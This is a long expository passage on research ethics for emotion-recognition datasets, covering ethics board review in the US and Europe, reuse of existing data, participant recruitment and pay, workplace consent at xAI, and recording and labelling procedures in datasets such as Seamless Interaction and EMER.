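Researchers can still use this exemption for a study that deceives participants if the participants agree beforehand to being misled, for example by signing a statement that they will learn the study's real purpose only at the end. The exemption could cover a harmless study in which a hidden person poses as a chatbot, but not one that insults participants without warning, because the researchers intend the insult to upset them.

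A study labeled exempt may still have been checked by someone other than the researchers. Federal guidance advises institutions not to let researchers decide whether their own studies are exempt, and at most universities the board's office decides.

### European practice

Institutions can reach different ethics decisions about the same participants. According to the eye-tracking study *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026), the ethics committee of the Hertie School in Berlin approved its national sample, while the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Florida State University exempted the same sample from full review. Despite the exemption, participants consented separately to the study and to the eye tracking.

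European countries have no common equivalent of the American rules for behavioural research. EU law requires ethical review of drug trials, but for a study of facial expressions the requirement comes from national law, university policy, a journal or a funder. Applicants for EU research grants have to assess the ethical issues themselves, and the European Commission can ask for further steps before it pays.

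Finland's national guidelines require researchers in the human sciences to seek ethical review if a study has certain features, such as departing from informed consent, exposing people to exceptionally strong stimuli, or risking mental harm beyond that of everyday life. A siren sounded without warning or a film of a killing could well qualify, but calm landscapes would not. Sweden has long required a national authority's approval for research that uses sensitive personal data, including existing data. A Swedish team might therefore need approval to study a debate about refugees because of the political opinions in it, even if nobody found the session unpleasant.

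Ethical review does not replace the GDPR's risk assessment, which concerns personal data. A study could pass that assessment and still treat people badly during recording.

### Companies and vendors

A US company that pays for its own recordings usually has no federal duty to have an ethics board review them. A few states require more. Maryland, for example, extends the federal rules to all research on people. But a platform that hires improvisers to act out emotions for a client's AI model may not count as doing research, so in most places no board has to review the scripts.

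In these cases, the company decides who reviews the project. *GroupAffect-4* (Seikavandi, Modica and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 40 people who, in groups of four, negotiated, pooled information and played a game with shared money. The project was led from GN, a Danish maker of hearing aids and headsets, with researchers at three Danish universities. GN Hearing's legal department reviewed and approved the information given to participants, who consented in writing.

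The tasks were mild, and the team keeps the raw audio behind a data use agreement because voices can identify people. Still, legal review differs from ethical review because lawyers protect the company. This often protects participants too, since a misleading form is a legal risk, but a lawyer has no particular duty to ask whether a task is unkind or whether the research is worth the discomfort.

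A company can instead pay an independent board to review its study. This gives the board a reason to please the company, although a university board also works for the institution whose research it judges. If university staff help run the sessions, their university's board may have to review their part.

Hiring through a vendor also leaves a gap in oversight, even when a review board has approved the study. *EmoSign* (2025), a dataset of emotion in American Sign Language, had board approval and used annotators hired through a vendor. The team disclosed what it paid the vendor but did not know what each annotator received. Boards often treat annotators as workers rather than participants, so a team that cares about their pay has to write it into the contract. A team that cares how the vendor's moderators explain consent has to write that in too.

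### What boards leave out, and the tools that cover it

Under US rules, review boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board can ask whether a debater will be upset during the recording, but it is not supposed to weigh the chance that someone will use the recordings to build software that monitors refugees at a border. Many objections to emotion recognition concern its later use, so researchers in the field have written their own rules and checklists.

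One of the oldest policies on ethical review comes from the affective computing group at MIT. The MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments* requires prior approval from the university's committee for all experiments on people, including those that try to evoke emotion with films or activities. Participants can ask to be told what an experiment may reveal about them. Few consent procedures offer this, though it is useful when sensors might pick up a heart problem or a questionnaire might suggest depression.

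The policy also gives participants "absolute authority" over releasing anything that breaches their anonymity, and lets them have their data deleted at any time. A laboratory could not keep these promises for a public video dataset. The policy cites the 1994 edition of the federal consent rules.

*Ethical Considerations and Checklist for Affective Research With Wearables* (Behnke, Saganowski and colleagues, 2024) identifies 33 risks in studies that follow people through daily life. The risks fall into four areas: the experience of taking part, privacy, data management, and access and usability. Access is easy to overlook. EmoPhone, for instance, could include only students with Android phones. The paper suggests ways to reduce each risk and summarises the advice in a checklist. Twenty-six ethics committee members and researchers rated the advice favourably and helped to refine it, but their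 ratings don't measure whether studies that follow it do less harm.

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) gives more space to questions about purpose. It lists fifty considerations in five groups: task design, data, method, impact and evaluation, and privacy and social groups. The paper concentrates on written text, but a team planning recordings could use much of the list, which covers who benefits from automation, who is missing from the data, whether one label can be "right", and whether people can delete their information.

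Mohammad takes no position on whether anyone should build emotion recognition, but he says that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state. He warns against "ethics washing", which generally means using a show of ethics to deflect criticism, and a completed checklist can be used this way. He also presents the sheet as one view among many, so a board should treat it as a source of questions, not as a standard to pass.

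Conferences influence researchers more than checklists do because researchers need to publish. ACII, the main conference on affective computing, started with lenient rules, and other conferences have since set their own.

| Conference | What authors provide | Length |
|---|---|---|
| ACII 2022 | A compulsory answer on the submission site; a statement in the paper "highly recommended" | Not fixed |
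| ACII 2025 | An ethical impact statement in the paper | Up to one page beyond the normal limit |
| FG 2025 | A compulsory ethical impact statement, published with the paper | From one paragraph to one extra page |
| ICMI 2026 | A compulsory statement on safe and responsible innovation | About 100 words, within the normal limit |

The first two rows come from an ACII paper template (2022) and the call for papers in AAAC's *ACII 2025* (2025), and the last comes from ICMI's *Submission Guidelines for Authors* (2026). A hundred words is enough to name a risk but leaves little room to weigh it, and at ICMI a longer statement leaves less space for the research.

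FG 2025 (2025), a conference on face and gesture recognition, has the most detailed requirements. Its guidelines draw on a similar document for ACII 2023. Authors and reviewers use the same checklist to confirm that a valid ethics board approved or exempted every study, or that the paper justifies going without board review. The paper must also discuss the risks of harm to participants and society, what the team did to reduce them, and why the benefits outweigh the risks that remain. Reviewers may reject a paper if its benefits do not outweigh serious remaining risks.

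For studies of people, the paper must cover consent, payment and the protection of vulnerable groups. It must state whether participants explicitly agreed to this use of their data, including any sharing with third parties, and justify any use they did not agree to. Anyone testing a new language model on recordings from before 2008 would probably have to justify that use.

FG's organisers say that board approval is a good start, but that boards usually focus on participants rather than wider harm. The fairness conference FAccT (2026) similarly tells authors that approval may be necessary but not sufficient. But authors write their ethics statements when they submit a paper, after the recording is over. A team that drafts its FG statement while planning the sessions can still drop a task, narrow the release or decide against the project.

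Journals could require board approval, and one considered it. After ACII 2019, attendees met the editors of *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* to discuss asking authors to declare that they had obtained their data ethically and with a board's approval. *Ethics in Affective Computing*, a first-hand account on the website of Blueskeye, a company that analyses faces and voices, reports that the journal did not adopt the idea because it might shut out researchers who work without a strict ethical framework. That concern was reasonable, since some regions have few boards. FG's organisers addressed it by accepting a good explanation in place of approval.

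### How often review happens

The best-known count of ethical reviews in language technology comes from *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (Santy, Rani and Choudhury, 2021), which searched papers from the field's main conferences, journals and workshops for terms such as "ethics committee" and "consent form". Fewer than 0.8% of papers since 2006 had sought ethical approval. In 2019 and 2020, about 35% of papers at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, used such terms, compared with under 2.5% at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and under 0.35% at Interspeech, a speech conference.

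Most of the papers did not need ethical review, so these percentages do not measure misconduct. Papers that build or evaluate datasets are a better comparison. Of 42 such papers at one leading conference in 2020, only one had ethics board approval, though some of the other 41 may have used text that did not need review.

The count may also be too high. Santy and colleagues report that about 94% of the 210 papers they checked by hand had obtained approval, but also that 29 mentioned a consent form but no board. So at most 181 papers, or 86%, mentioned a board's involvement.

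Company papers mentioned ethical review least often. Among papers from 2012 to 2020, 52 of 7,730 from universities mentioned it, compared with 1 of 841 from companies. At the universities' rate, five or six company papers would have mentioned it. Santy and colleagues suggest that companies may collect less data from people, or may collect it in a separate process that their papers don't describe. The second explanation would fit the large vendor collections, where the person writing the paper may never have seen the consent form.

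Reviews of emotion research also found gaps. *Emotion Recognition Using Wearables* (2019) found only five studies that mentioned an ethics committee and called this surprising. In *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024), several of the listed studies name the board that approved them. Others, from 2018, report only that participants and parents signed a consent form, although one would expect a board to review research with autistic children.

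There seems to be no comparable count for the emotion datasets of 2025 and 2026. Some individual papers are encouraging, such as the one by Jammot and colleagues, which gives the ETH Zurich commission's approval number for egoEMOTION so that anyone can check it. But a few well-documented datasets don't show what the rest of the field does. Conference checklists now ask about approval, which gives authors a stronger reason to mention it, so more reporting would not prove that more teams seek review.

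### Whether reuse needs its own review

Many papers record nobody and train software on existing datasets. They often argue that they need no review because the people who made the datasets had approval. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), for example, compares language models with brain recordings from two emotion datasets, FACED and SEED-V. On the checklist of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, it marks the question about board approval as not applicable, on the grounds that it did no new research on people and the original teams had approval. *Multi-dataset Joint Pre-training of Emotional EEG Enables Generalizable Affective Computing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that it uses only public datasets.

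There is a good case for not requiring a new ethical review each time researchers reuse a dataset. Nothing new happens to the participants, and nobody contacts them. The first board has already examined the consent form, and a second would read much the same documents. Requiring review for every download would add months of work to a project that compares many datasets, and would leave board members less time to review studies that insult participants or put their hands in ice water. Under the US rules, research on existing data counts as research on people only if the data are private and the researcher can readily identify someone from them. Research on brain recordings labelled with participant numbers often won't meet that definition.

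But that last argument depends on the data, and the first team's approval doesn't affect it. The board that approved the collection of a dataset reviewed the first team's plan and never saw what a stranger would do with the data years later. If a laboratory downloads videos of recognisable faces and runs software that scores each person for depression, it produces new private information about people it could identify. The US definition covers researchers who generate such information as well as those who collect it.

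American researchers can still avoid full review in some of these cases. One exemption covers identifiable information that is publicly available. Another covers researchers who keep no identifying details, do not contact the participants and do not try to identify them. This would suit a team that extracts lip-corner movements and keeps no faces. A third requires the participants' broad consent, and a board must still check that the new study falls within it.

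Some shared datasets probably don't count as "publicly available". Jammot and colleagues treat egoEMOTION's videos as inherently identifying. They give access only to permanent academic staff who sign an agreement, because they fear that others might use the data for profiling or targeted advertising. An American laboratory would therefore have trouble describing the videos as public.

Some data holders require a second ethical review before other researchers can use their recordings. The Indiana researchers plan to put the children's videos, with faces masked where necessary, on Databrary, a repository for research video. Only researchers with approval from an ethics board at their own institution will have access. FG's guidelines for authors also state that using existing data does not settle every ethical question.

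A public licence is a weaker justification than an earlier ethics approval. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) prints faces from Adience, a set of Flickr photographs, and marks ethics approval as "not applicable". It states that the people shown consented to publication because Adience contains only photographs deliberately shared under a Creative Commons licence. Andrews and colleagues criticise this inference, and Adience includes photographs of babies, who cannot give consent themselves.

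Researchers who reuse coded brain recordings are probably right that they need no full review, but they are wrong to base this on an earlier team's approval. A laboratory that reasoned the same way about recognisable video could skip a review it needs. Santy and colleagues found only one paper whose researchers had sought approval to repurpose data and add new labels, so few seem to ask.

Asking an ethics board about reusing a dataset takes little work. A laboratory that wants K-EmoCon's 21 released videos could send its board's office one page that states the dataset's consent terms, the new purpose, any new labels and who will have the files. The office can then confirm that the study is exempt or ask for more information, and the laboratory can report the decision in its paper.

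The NeurIPS checklist makes it easy not to ask an ethics board about reusing old recordings. Authors can answer "not applicable" if their paper involves no research with human subjects, and they decide for themselves whether old recordings count. *FEEL* (2026), which compares methods across existing emotion datasets, answered "yes" without explanation to the question about instructions and pay for human participants, but "not applicable" to the next question, about board approval. Readers cannot tell from these answers whether a board's office found the work exempt or was never told about it.

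## Recruiting people and preparing them for recording

A team starts recruiting once an ethics board has approved the study or a company has decided that it doesn't need ethics approval. Onboarding runs from first contact with a participant to the start of recording, and includes the invitation, screening, explanation, consent and instructions. Participants learn most of what they will ever know about the project during onboarding, often from someone who did not design it.

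### The invitation

University invitations tend to be short and specific. USC's *Be Part of a Socially Assistive Robotics Research Study!* (2025) offered students aged 18 or over a $12 gift card to fill in a survey, talk to a robot for 15 minutes, and then do a second survey and an interview. The flyer gives the name of the professor in charge and the ethics board's reference number, so students can check both.

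Applicants for paid improvisation work learn less about the purpose. Handshake's *Improv Actor* listing offered $74 an hour to perform unscripted scenes over video for "one of the leading AI companies", which it did not name. heise online noticed that Handshake did not specify what the recordings were for. An actor could not tell whether the client wanted software that understands emotion or software that performs it, perhaps in a voice like the actor's own. Applicants had to upload a résumé and verify their identity before Handshake matched them with a project. Handshake may explain more after that, but applicants who have already put in this effort are less likely to walk away. According to Semafor, demand for Handshake's data has tripled since summer 2025, so more people will probably see similar listings.

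People who accept an invitation to be recorded differ from those who don't. For Seamless Interaction, Agrawal and colleagues recruited adult native English speakers and sought a mix of ages, genders and backgrounds. About half of the participants (2,260) also chose to complete a personality questionnaire. They were more often extraverted and open to new experiences than a representative sample of American adults, as might be expected of people willing to talk to a stranger on camera. Shy people are harder to recruit, and software trained mostly on outgoing people may misread them.

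### What people earn

Hourly rates for recorded people vary, even within one project. The UC San Diego study offers $10 for 15 minutes in its one-page consent form, $10 for 20 minutes in a six-page form, and $20 for 20 minutes in a New York version. The screens that participants work through on site, in UC San Diego's *Consent of Participant in Research*, offer $20 for 15 minutes. Outside universities, Business Insider reported in 2025 that Meta was paying people $50 an hour, through the data firm Appen, to make facial expressions and small talk on camera. A vendor in the same city as the university offered $100 for an hour of simple movements, according to DataForce's *Data Contributor*.

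| Work | Pay | Stated time | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego, six-page form | $10 | 20 minutes | $30 |
| UC San Diego, one-page form | $10 | 15 minutes | $40 |
| USC, robot study | $12 | 15 minutes, plus surveys and an interview | Under $48 |
| Meta, through Appen | By the hour | Varies | $50 |
| UC San Diego, New York version | $20 | 20 minutes | $60 |
| Handshake, improvisation | By the hour | Varies | $74 |
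| UC San Diego, on-site screens | $20 | 15 minutes | $80 |
| DataForce, filmed movement | $100 | 60 minutes | $100 |

The short sessions pay less per hour than they seem to. On the San Diego screens, participants have two three-minute conversations and three writing tasks of up to 90 seconds each, which together take up to ten and a half minutes. That leaves as little as four and a half minutes of a 15-minute session for consent, attaching the devices, several questionnaires and a decision about releasing the video. If the visit takes 25 minutes, the $20 payment works out at $48 an hour, or about $14 an hour for a participant who also travels for half an hour each way.

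Pay also has little to do with how much a person reveals. The best-paid job in the table consists mostly of moving about. In the San Diego study, participants discover in the second conversation that they have to tell the other person about something they see as a weakness in themselves. Neither the one-page form nor the six-page form mentions this task, and the longer one describes the risks as no greater than those of everyday conversation. A survey at the end provides a good safeguard by letting participants have all their data erased or choose whether researchers may store and share it, but by then they have already told a stranger about the weakness.

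Agrawal and colleagues write that Meta's participants were paid "for their time", without giving an amount. All these rates are for participants' time, although the recording may stay in use for decades. Screen actors often earn more when a studio reuses their performance. A flat fee is reasonable when a university gives its dataset away, because it has no income to share. It is harder to justify when a company sells the recordings or builds a product from them, and participants can't judge the fee unless the company tells them which it is doing.

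### Why people agree, and what worries them

Some of the best evidence on participants' own views comes from *Understanding Privacy Risks and Perceived Benefits in Open Dataset Collection* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2022), a study of 100 students at South Korean universities. For four weeks, an app and wearable sensors collected 31 types of data from them for emotion research, including location, app use, heart rate, and records of calls and messages but not their contents. Each student attended an orientation, received a document describing every data stream, and signed a consent form after hearing that the researchers would publish the data without names. The students also had to answer at least ten short questionnaires a day. They earned about $85, or roughly 30 cents per questionnaire if they answered all 280.

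Students rated money as their strongest motive, at an average of 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, ahead of contributing to science (4.32) and an interest in AI services (3.89). Interviewees also described other motives. One laughed that of course they had done it for the money, but had later come to care about the scientific contribution. Another joined with a friend so they could compare how much they exercised.

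Before the study began, students chose whether the researchers could release all their data or only some types. Only 15 of the 100 held anything back, most often their location, app use or notifications. Lee and colleagues interviewed all 15, along with 11 of the others. One man feared that his location data would show regular visits to his girlfriend's house, and that someone might compare them with his heart rate. Another student withheld call and message records to hide how few friends they had. A third student had symptoms of depression and worried that someone close to them at the university would recognise them in the data. The first two knew their names would not appear but still hated the thought of a stranger judging them. Participants in a video dataset have more reason to feel this way, because the stranger can also see their faces.

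Most interviewees had forgotten which data the researchers were collecting and why, although they had attended an orientation and received the document only a month earlier. One remembered that someone had explained it, but not what they had said. Another suspected that the timing and distance between keystrokes could reveal passwords, and did not see how they related to emotion. The document listed the data types without giving the reason for each. A video team could make the same mistake by listing "facial landmarks" on a form without saying that software will use them to judge how someone feels.

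Having a choice may make people less careful. One student had assumed that accepting payment meant giving up any right to the data, and was so relieved to have the option of holding some back that they released everything. Lee and colleagues link such reactions to the "control paradox", in which people who feel in control take more risks. This is a plausible interpretation of one person's account. Separate choices are still worth offering, but the example suggests that participants also need to hear what could go wrong with each one.

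Lee and colleagues then offered the 15 cautious students about $8 more to release everything. Three were willing, and another called the researchers cheapskates and said a higher offer might work. Paying more for fuller release pressures the people who most need the money to give up their privacy, so it would be fairer to pay everyone the same, whatever they agree to release.

One student had agreed only out of loyalty to the university and would have refused another institution. But an open dataset is meant to be shared with other institutions. Because students like this one trust the people recruiting them, the consent form has to make clear that others will also use the data.

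These findings probably understate people's worries, because anyone very concerned about privacy could have chosen not to take part. The participants were also mostly science and engineering students. About two-thirds of K-EmoCon's debaters agreed to disclose their faces and voices, compared with the 85% who released everything in this study. People may guard their faces more closely than their phone records, which would explain the gap, but the studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

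### When an employer, teacher or doctor asks

People find it harder to refuse a request from someone who has power over them, such as an employer. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI asked more than 200 of its employees to have their faces recorded while they talked with colleagues, to train its chatbot Grok on their facial expressions. Tangermann's *Leaked Documents Show xAI Employees Were Alarmed* summarises what Business Insider reported about the project, called Skippy, from internal documents and messages. The conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Suggested topics included how to "secretly manipulate people to get your way" and whether the employees would date someone with children.

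At an introductory session, one worker asked whether xAI could make their face say something they had never said. The consent form stated that the company would use the recordings only for training and "not to create a digital version of you". Some employees were not satisfied and opted out.

Two articles summarise the Wall Street Journal's later, more detailed report on the terms. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data*, xAI asked its AI tutors, who rate the chatbot's answers, to sign a form before a staff meeting in April 2025. The form gave the company a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free" licence to use their likeness. At the meeting, a company lawyer said xAI wanted their faces and voices to teach its avatars to seem more human. Nobody told the tutors clearly whether they could refuse. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly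 Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* adds that when several people asked how to withdraw, the project leader referred them to the contacts listed on a slide.

A week later, the tutors received a notice that providing such data, including audio and video recordings, was "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission". It is unclear whether anyone was able to refuse after that. In July, xAI released its first avatars, including Ani, an anime-style girlfriend that users can prompt to talk explicitly about sex. Some employees who had provided recordings disliked how sexualised Ani was. xAI answered a request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies."

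Nothing in the reports contradicts the promise not to create a digital version of anyone. A model can learn from 200 people how a face moves when someone flirts or sulks, then apply those movements to a cartoon that resembles none of them. But the licence was much broader than the promise. It was perpetual, which left no way to withdraw, and sub-licensable, which let the company pass the rights on to others. An employee who relied on the promise might have missed that the form allowed nearly everything else. Tutors who had signed to help an avatar seem more human also had no obvious reason to expect that the avatar would be sexual.

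Under the GDPR, consent that someone gives because their job requires it is almost certainly invalid. American law is more lenient. Even Illinois's otherwise strict biometric privacy law accepts a written release that an employee signs as a condition of employment.

xAI later offered money for a different kind of data. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026), the company asked employees for their own tax returns as training data for Grok and promised $420 in exchange. Two months later, it still hadn't paid. An offer is better than a requirement, but an outside contractor with an unpaid invoice can take the work elsewhere, while an employee has to raise the matter with the people who decide their salary. A company that needs faces would do better to hire strangers. If it does invite its own staff, someone outside their chain of command should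 handle the invitations and keep the names of those who decline from their managers.

Students are in a similar but milder position when a teacher invites them to take part. Someone who doesn't teach them should recruit them, and if taking part earns course credit, those who decline need another way to earn it that takes a similar amount of work.

Pressure to take part can also come from the other participant. In Seamless Interaction, roughly 13% of the pairs who already knew each other were coworkers. An assistant may find it awkward to refuse if their manager suggests signing up together. The team can reduce this pressure by contacting each person separately and letting either one drop out without telling the other why.

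Patients may worry that refusing will affect their treatment. UC San Diego's longer form tells them they can say no even if the person inviting them belongs to their healthcare team. This is useful, but patients may still feel ungrateful if they refuse, so it is safer for someone with no part in their care to invite them.

Adults consent to recordings on children's behalf, and that consent usually lasts a long time. DataForce's *Encore Video Collection*, a study in Hollywood that records natural movement and facial expressions, requires a parent or guardian to consent for anyone under 18 and supervise them during a visit of up to 90 minutes. Supervision protects the child during the visit but does little about what happens to the footage later. MultiMediate (2026), a yearly competition in analysing social behaviour, has added recordings of children interacting with each other and with a robot,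 which contestants use to train software that estimates how engaged someone is. A team that still holds identifiable footage when a child grows up should ask that person for their own consent.

### Arriving at a studio

Meta's Seamless Interaction has an unusually well-documented onboarding procedure. In Agrawal and colleagues' workflow, staff first explain the project and present a consent form, which people must sign to take part. A moderator then greets the participants and checks that they are not wearing "sensitive clothing". The paper does not define this phrase, but it probably means clothing with offensive logos or graphics, since later quality checks look for these on clothes and hats. However, religion is on the list of subjects to avoid, so a cautious vendor might wrongly object to a headscarf or a cross.

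The moderator shows the two people where to stand and offers stools in case they get tired. Their hands have to stay free for gestures, so they must not touch the stools or hold the scripts while talking. The moderator then gives the same spoken introduction in every session, telling participants to behave naturally, have fun and not let the cameras intimidate them. The moderator also explains that he or she may interrupt to save time and that this doesn't mean they have done anything wrong.

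The spoken introduction describes the project's goal as to "study how humans use visual cues in communication". In the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe a wider purpose, which is to help people build virtual agents, telepresence (meeting others through lifelike avatars) and tools that analyse video. They have already used the recordings to train models that generate facial expressions and gestures for avatars, including one that reacts to the other person's face with a smile. The stated goal covers part of this work, but someone who heard only the introduction would probably imagine psychologists watching videos.

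Participants may have learned the rest from the consent form they signed beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues write that it covered the collection and use of participants' voice and image. Vendors were also supposed to explain the risks and benefits. The paper's appendices include the introduction, the list of subjects to avoid and the workflow, but not the form, so readers can't tell whether participants agreed to avatars or to public release. Publishing the blank form with the dataset would let later users check what participants had agreed to. UC San Diego's consent forms are already online.

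One extra sentence in the introduction would be enough to tell participants about the use, such as "Engineers will use these recordings to make computer characters that move and react like people." Participants who hear this may smile less, or more, but that would be a weak reason to leave it out. People soon get absorbed in conversation, and the project doesn't depend on surprise as a study that startles people with a siren does. A team that is still worried could tell participants at the end of the session instead and ask again for permission.

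### Thirteen subjects to avoid

The spoken introduction rules out personal details such as phone numbers, addresses and emails, whether the participants' own or someone else's. The longer list that moderators passed on covers ethnicity, finances, trade union membership, politics, health, bodily characteristics such as fingerprints and skin colour, religion, sexual orientation, official identity numbers, criminal record, citizenship, precise location, and transgender, intersex or non-binary gender.

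Most of these entries closely match the GDPR's special categories of data, although Meta made all the recordings in the United States. The list therefore seems meant more to avoid holding legally sensitive data than to avoid upsetting participants. It includes union membership but not bereavement, divorce or abuse. Moderators also had instructions to keep participants away from violence, discrimination, harassment and anything that would cause undue discomfort. These instructions cover some of what the list omits, but each moderator has to judge which topics qualify.

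Some people will find the list harder to follow than others. The project recruited romantic partners, and two women in a couple could hardly talk about their life together without revealing their sexual orientation. A man and a woman would reveal theirs too, but a moderator is much less likely to notice. A non-binary participant would have to avoid the subject of gender, which other people touch on whenever they say "as a mother" or "my husband". If moderators enforced the list strictly, the conversations would leave out parts of some people's ordinary lives, and software trained on the recordings would have fewer examples of those people talking freely.

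Meta's participants also had a lot to remember, since they had to keep thirteen subjects in mind during an hour of conversation while trying to express true feelings. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study forgot explanations within a month. If someone let a detail slip, Meta's moderator was supposed to have it cut and remind them of the rules. A team with a smaller budget would do better to write prompts that don't invite such details and to give participants a short card with examples, such as "say 'my boss', not her name".

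After the introduction, the moderator starts the cameras and asks the pair to begin. Both read the first prompt silently and put the script down, and the person named in the prompt starts to speak. The released clip begins with that first word. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20% of each recorded hour consists of reading, questions to the moderator and remarks outside the task, which Meta left out of the release. Participants should still know that the cameras keep running between prompts, because people who think they are not being recorded may say things they would not say on camera.

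### Joining from home

Participants in Hume-DaiKon recorded their conversations outside a studio. According to Tzirakis and colleagues, software screened them with a microphone check and a spoken question in their native language, such as "How was your weekend?", and a language model checked whether the answer was relevant and fluent. The platform then paired people from similar parts of the world, who talked for as long as they liked, with prompts about topics such as their last holiday.

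This is cheap and quick, and it avoids having to book rooms in several countries. It also keeps out bots and people who don't speak the language they signed up for. But a fluency test may also reject people who stutter, speak slowly after a stroke or use a dialect that the software handles badly. Tzirakis and colleagues do not report how many people failed or whether anyone reviewed the decisions. The dataset leaves out the speech of those who failed, so nobody can use it to check whether the test rejected such speakers.

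This kind of software is a poor substitute for a moderator in other ways. It can check whether an answer about the weekend makes sense, but it can't detect that the speaker is drunk, frightened or being watched by someone off camera. The paper mentions nobody who could step in if one stranger started to harass the other. People at home may also show more than they intend, such as family photographs or a child walking past the door, so the instructions should tell them to choose a plain background and to warn the people they live with.

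Consent is the least clear part of the procedure. Tzirakis and colleagues thank the participants but do not mention consent, pay or ethical review. In a post about the challenge, Hume AI states that all participants gave informed consent. The company makes the same assurance about the speech datasets it sells to developers for training voice generators and other systems. These statements establish that people agreed to something, but not whether they knew that challenge entrants would receive video of them. Entrants received the video under a licence agreement when Hume AI's *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Contest (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* opened on 6 April 2026.

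In Meta's studio, participants sign consent forms before any camera runs. On a platform like Hume AI's, the software has to process a person's voice to decide whether to admit them, so recording starts before the conversation and perhaps before the person has a partner. The platform should therefore explain the project and ask for consent before the microphone check, and tell people what happens to their recorded answer if they fail.

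It is not difficult to ask for consent clearly online. For the *Affectiva-MIT Facial Expression Dataset (AM-FED)*, McDuff, el Kaliouby and colleagues invited people in March 2011 to watch three Super Bowl advertisements on a website. Viewers could choose whether to let the site record their faces through their webcams, and whether to share the video with researchers outside MIT and the company Affectiva. Two questions are easier to understand than a long form, but they leave little room to explain what those other researchers might do with the video.

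Participants need more explanation before a recorded conversation than before watching a film. *Our Study Procedures* describes how one team prepares groups to be recorded in their own homes, a process that other remote projects could copy. The researchers first hold a video call with the whole group to explain what will happen and how they protect everyone's privacy, and to answer questions. If the group wants to go ahead, each member receives a separate consent form. Members fill in the questionnaires and watch a short training video about the recording devices only after they have signed.

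## Recording, transcribing and labelling a session

The team has to record the two debaters so that someone can later find the second when the student smiled, hear what she had just heard, and label her reaction. Mistakes in timing or transcription carry over into the labels, and few users of a dataset check the footage for them.

### Keeping picture, sound and words together

Picture and sound usually come from separate devices. A studio typically gives each person their own camera and microphone, and runs every device from a shared clock so that the files line up. At 30 frames a second, a half-second micro-expression fills 15 frames. If the sound runs half a second late, the expression will be matched to the wrong word.

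For Seamless Interaction, Agrawal and colleagues filmed each person in upright 4K video at that rate, with a microphone clipped to their clothes. They tried directional microphones in a few sessions but dropped them because they picked up too much of the other person's voice. This problem, called speaker bleed, can lead software to attribute one person's angry words to the other. The moderator checked that both recordings were running and aligned, and timed each conversation by hand.

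To produce the transcripts, software evened out the volume, removed the remaining bleed, marked the stretches that contained speech, and then ran WhisperX, a speech-recognition program that also estimates when each word starts and ends.

The manual time-keeping often went wrong. Agrawal and colleagues believe that errors still affect about 10% of interactions after corrections, or roughly 6,500 of the 64,739 short conversations. Some clips start or end at the wrong moment. Others carry the wrong prompt, probably because the list of prompts slipped by one place. A developer who uses the prompts to find examples of timid behaviour might then train a model on someone whose real prompt suggested arrogance. A simple safeguard is for the moderator to say the prompt's number aloud before each conversation, so that the raw recording shows which prompt was used.

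In rare cases, two people shared one participant number or one person had two. This matters most when someone withdraws, because the team might delete another participant's footage and keep the footage of the person who withdrew.

WhisperX also leaves out hesitations and false starts to make its transcripts readable. If the interrupted student really said "No, I... please, go on", the transcript would probably read "No, please, go on", losing a sign of her irritation. Agrawal and colleagues tried other systems that keep these details, but found that their transcripts were of lower quality overall. A small team could have a person correct the transcripts of the clips it plans to label.

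The accuracy of the word timings is harder to judge. Agrawal and colleagues report that 87% of interactions contain at least one word whose duration is more than three standard deviations from the average, but this doesn't establish how many timings are wrong. An average interaction lasts 3.8 minutes and, at 150 words a minute, contains about 565 words. If word durations followed a bell curve and there were no timing errors, about 78% of interactions of that length would still contain such a word. Checking a random sample of words by ear would give an estimate of the error rate.

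### Who decides what a clip shows

In Seamless Interaction, trained annotators chose which moments to label by searching part of the footage for times when a person looked or sounded noticeably different from usual. The participant came back about 24 hours after the session, and at most 36, to watch those moments and write down what they had felt or thought, and why. They could skip any moment they had nothing to write about.

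The annotators then wrote their own view of at least the moments that the participant had labelled, and described the visible movements. Reviewers outside the annotation team checked at least 20% of the work. This method produces labels such as "Annoyed, because he stopped listening". These contain more information than a single category, but researchers have to sort them before counting or comparing them.

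The method yielded 751 self-labels and 5,132 observer labels across 5,137 moments, so about 746 moments have both kinds and 4,386 have only an observer label. Some participants may not have returned, and others may have skipped moments they could not remember. A team that wants self-labels for most of its clips should plan for a second visit or ask for the labels on the same day.

Participants also saw only the moments that annotators had noticed, so someone who hid their annoyance well enough would never be asked about it, even though hidden annoyance is what observer labels miss. Letting people add their own moments would catch some of these cases. K-EmoCon avoided the problem by having people rate their emotions every five seconds, which meant they also rated many uneventful stretches.

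Watching the footage helps people remember, but it also shows them their own face. The student might see herself smiling and conclude that she had been calm. This could partly explain why speakers in IEMOCAP, who rated themselves while re-watching, agreed with observers more than speakers in MuSE did. A team could ask participants for one rating right after the conversation, before they see any video, and compare it with the later labels.

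### Felt and shown emotion in EMER

A few datasets hold separate labels for what a person felt and what their face showed. *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes EMER, a dataset of 1,303 recordings of 121 people aged 18 to 40. Each person watched 14 film clips while a camera filmed their face and an eye tracker followed their gaze and pupils. After each clip, they labelled what they had felt by choosing an emotion and rating its intensity, valence and arousal.

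EmotiEffNet, a program that classifies facial expressions, first assigned the shown label for every video. The team kept that label if it matched the felt label. If the two differed, four emotion experts labelled the face again, and a vote weighted by each labeller's estimated reliability decided the final shown label.

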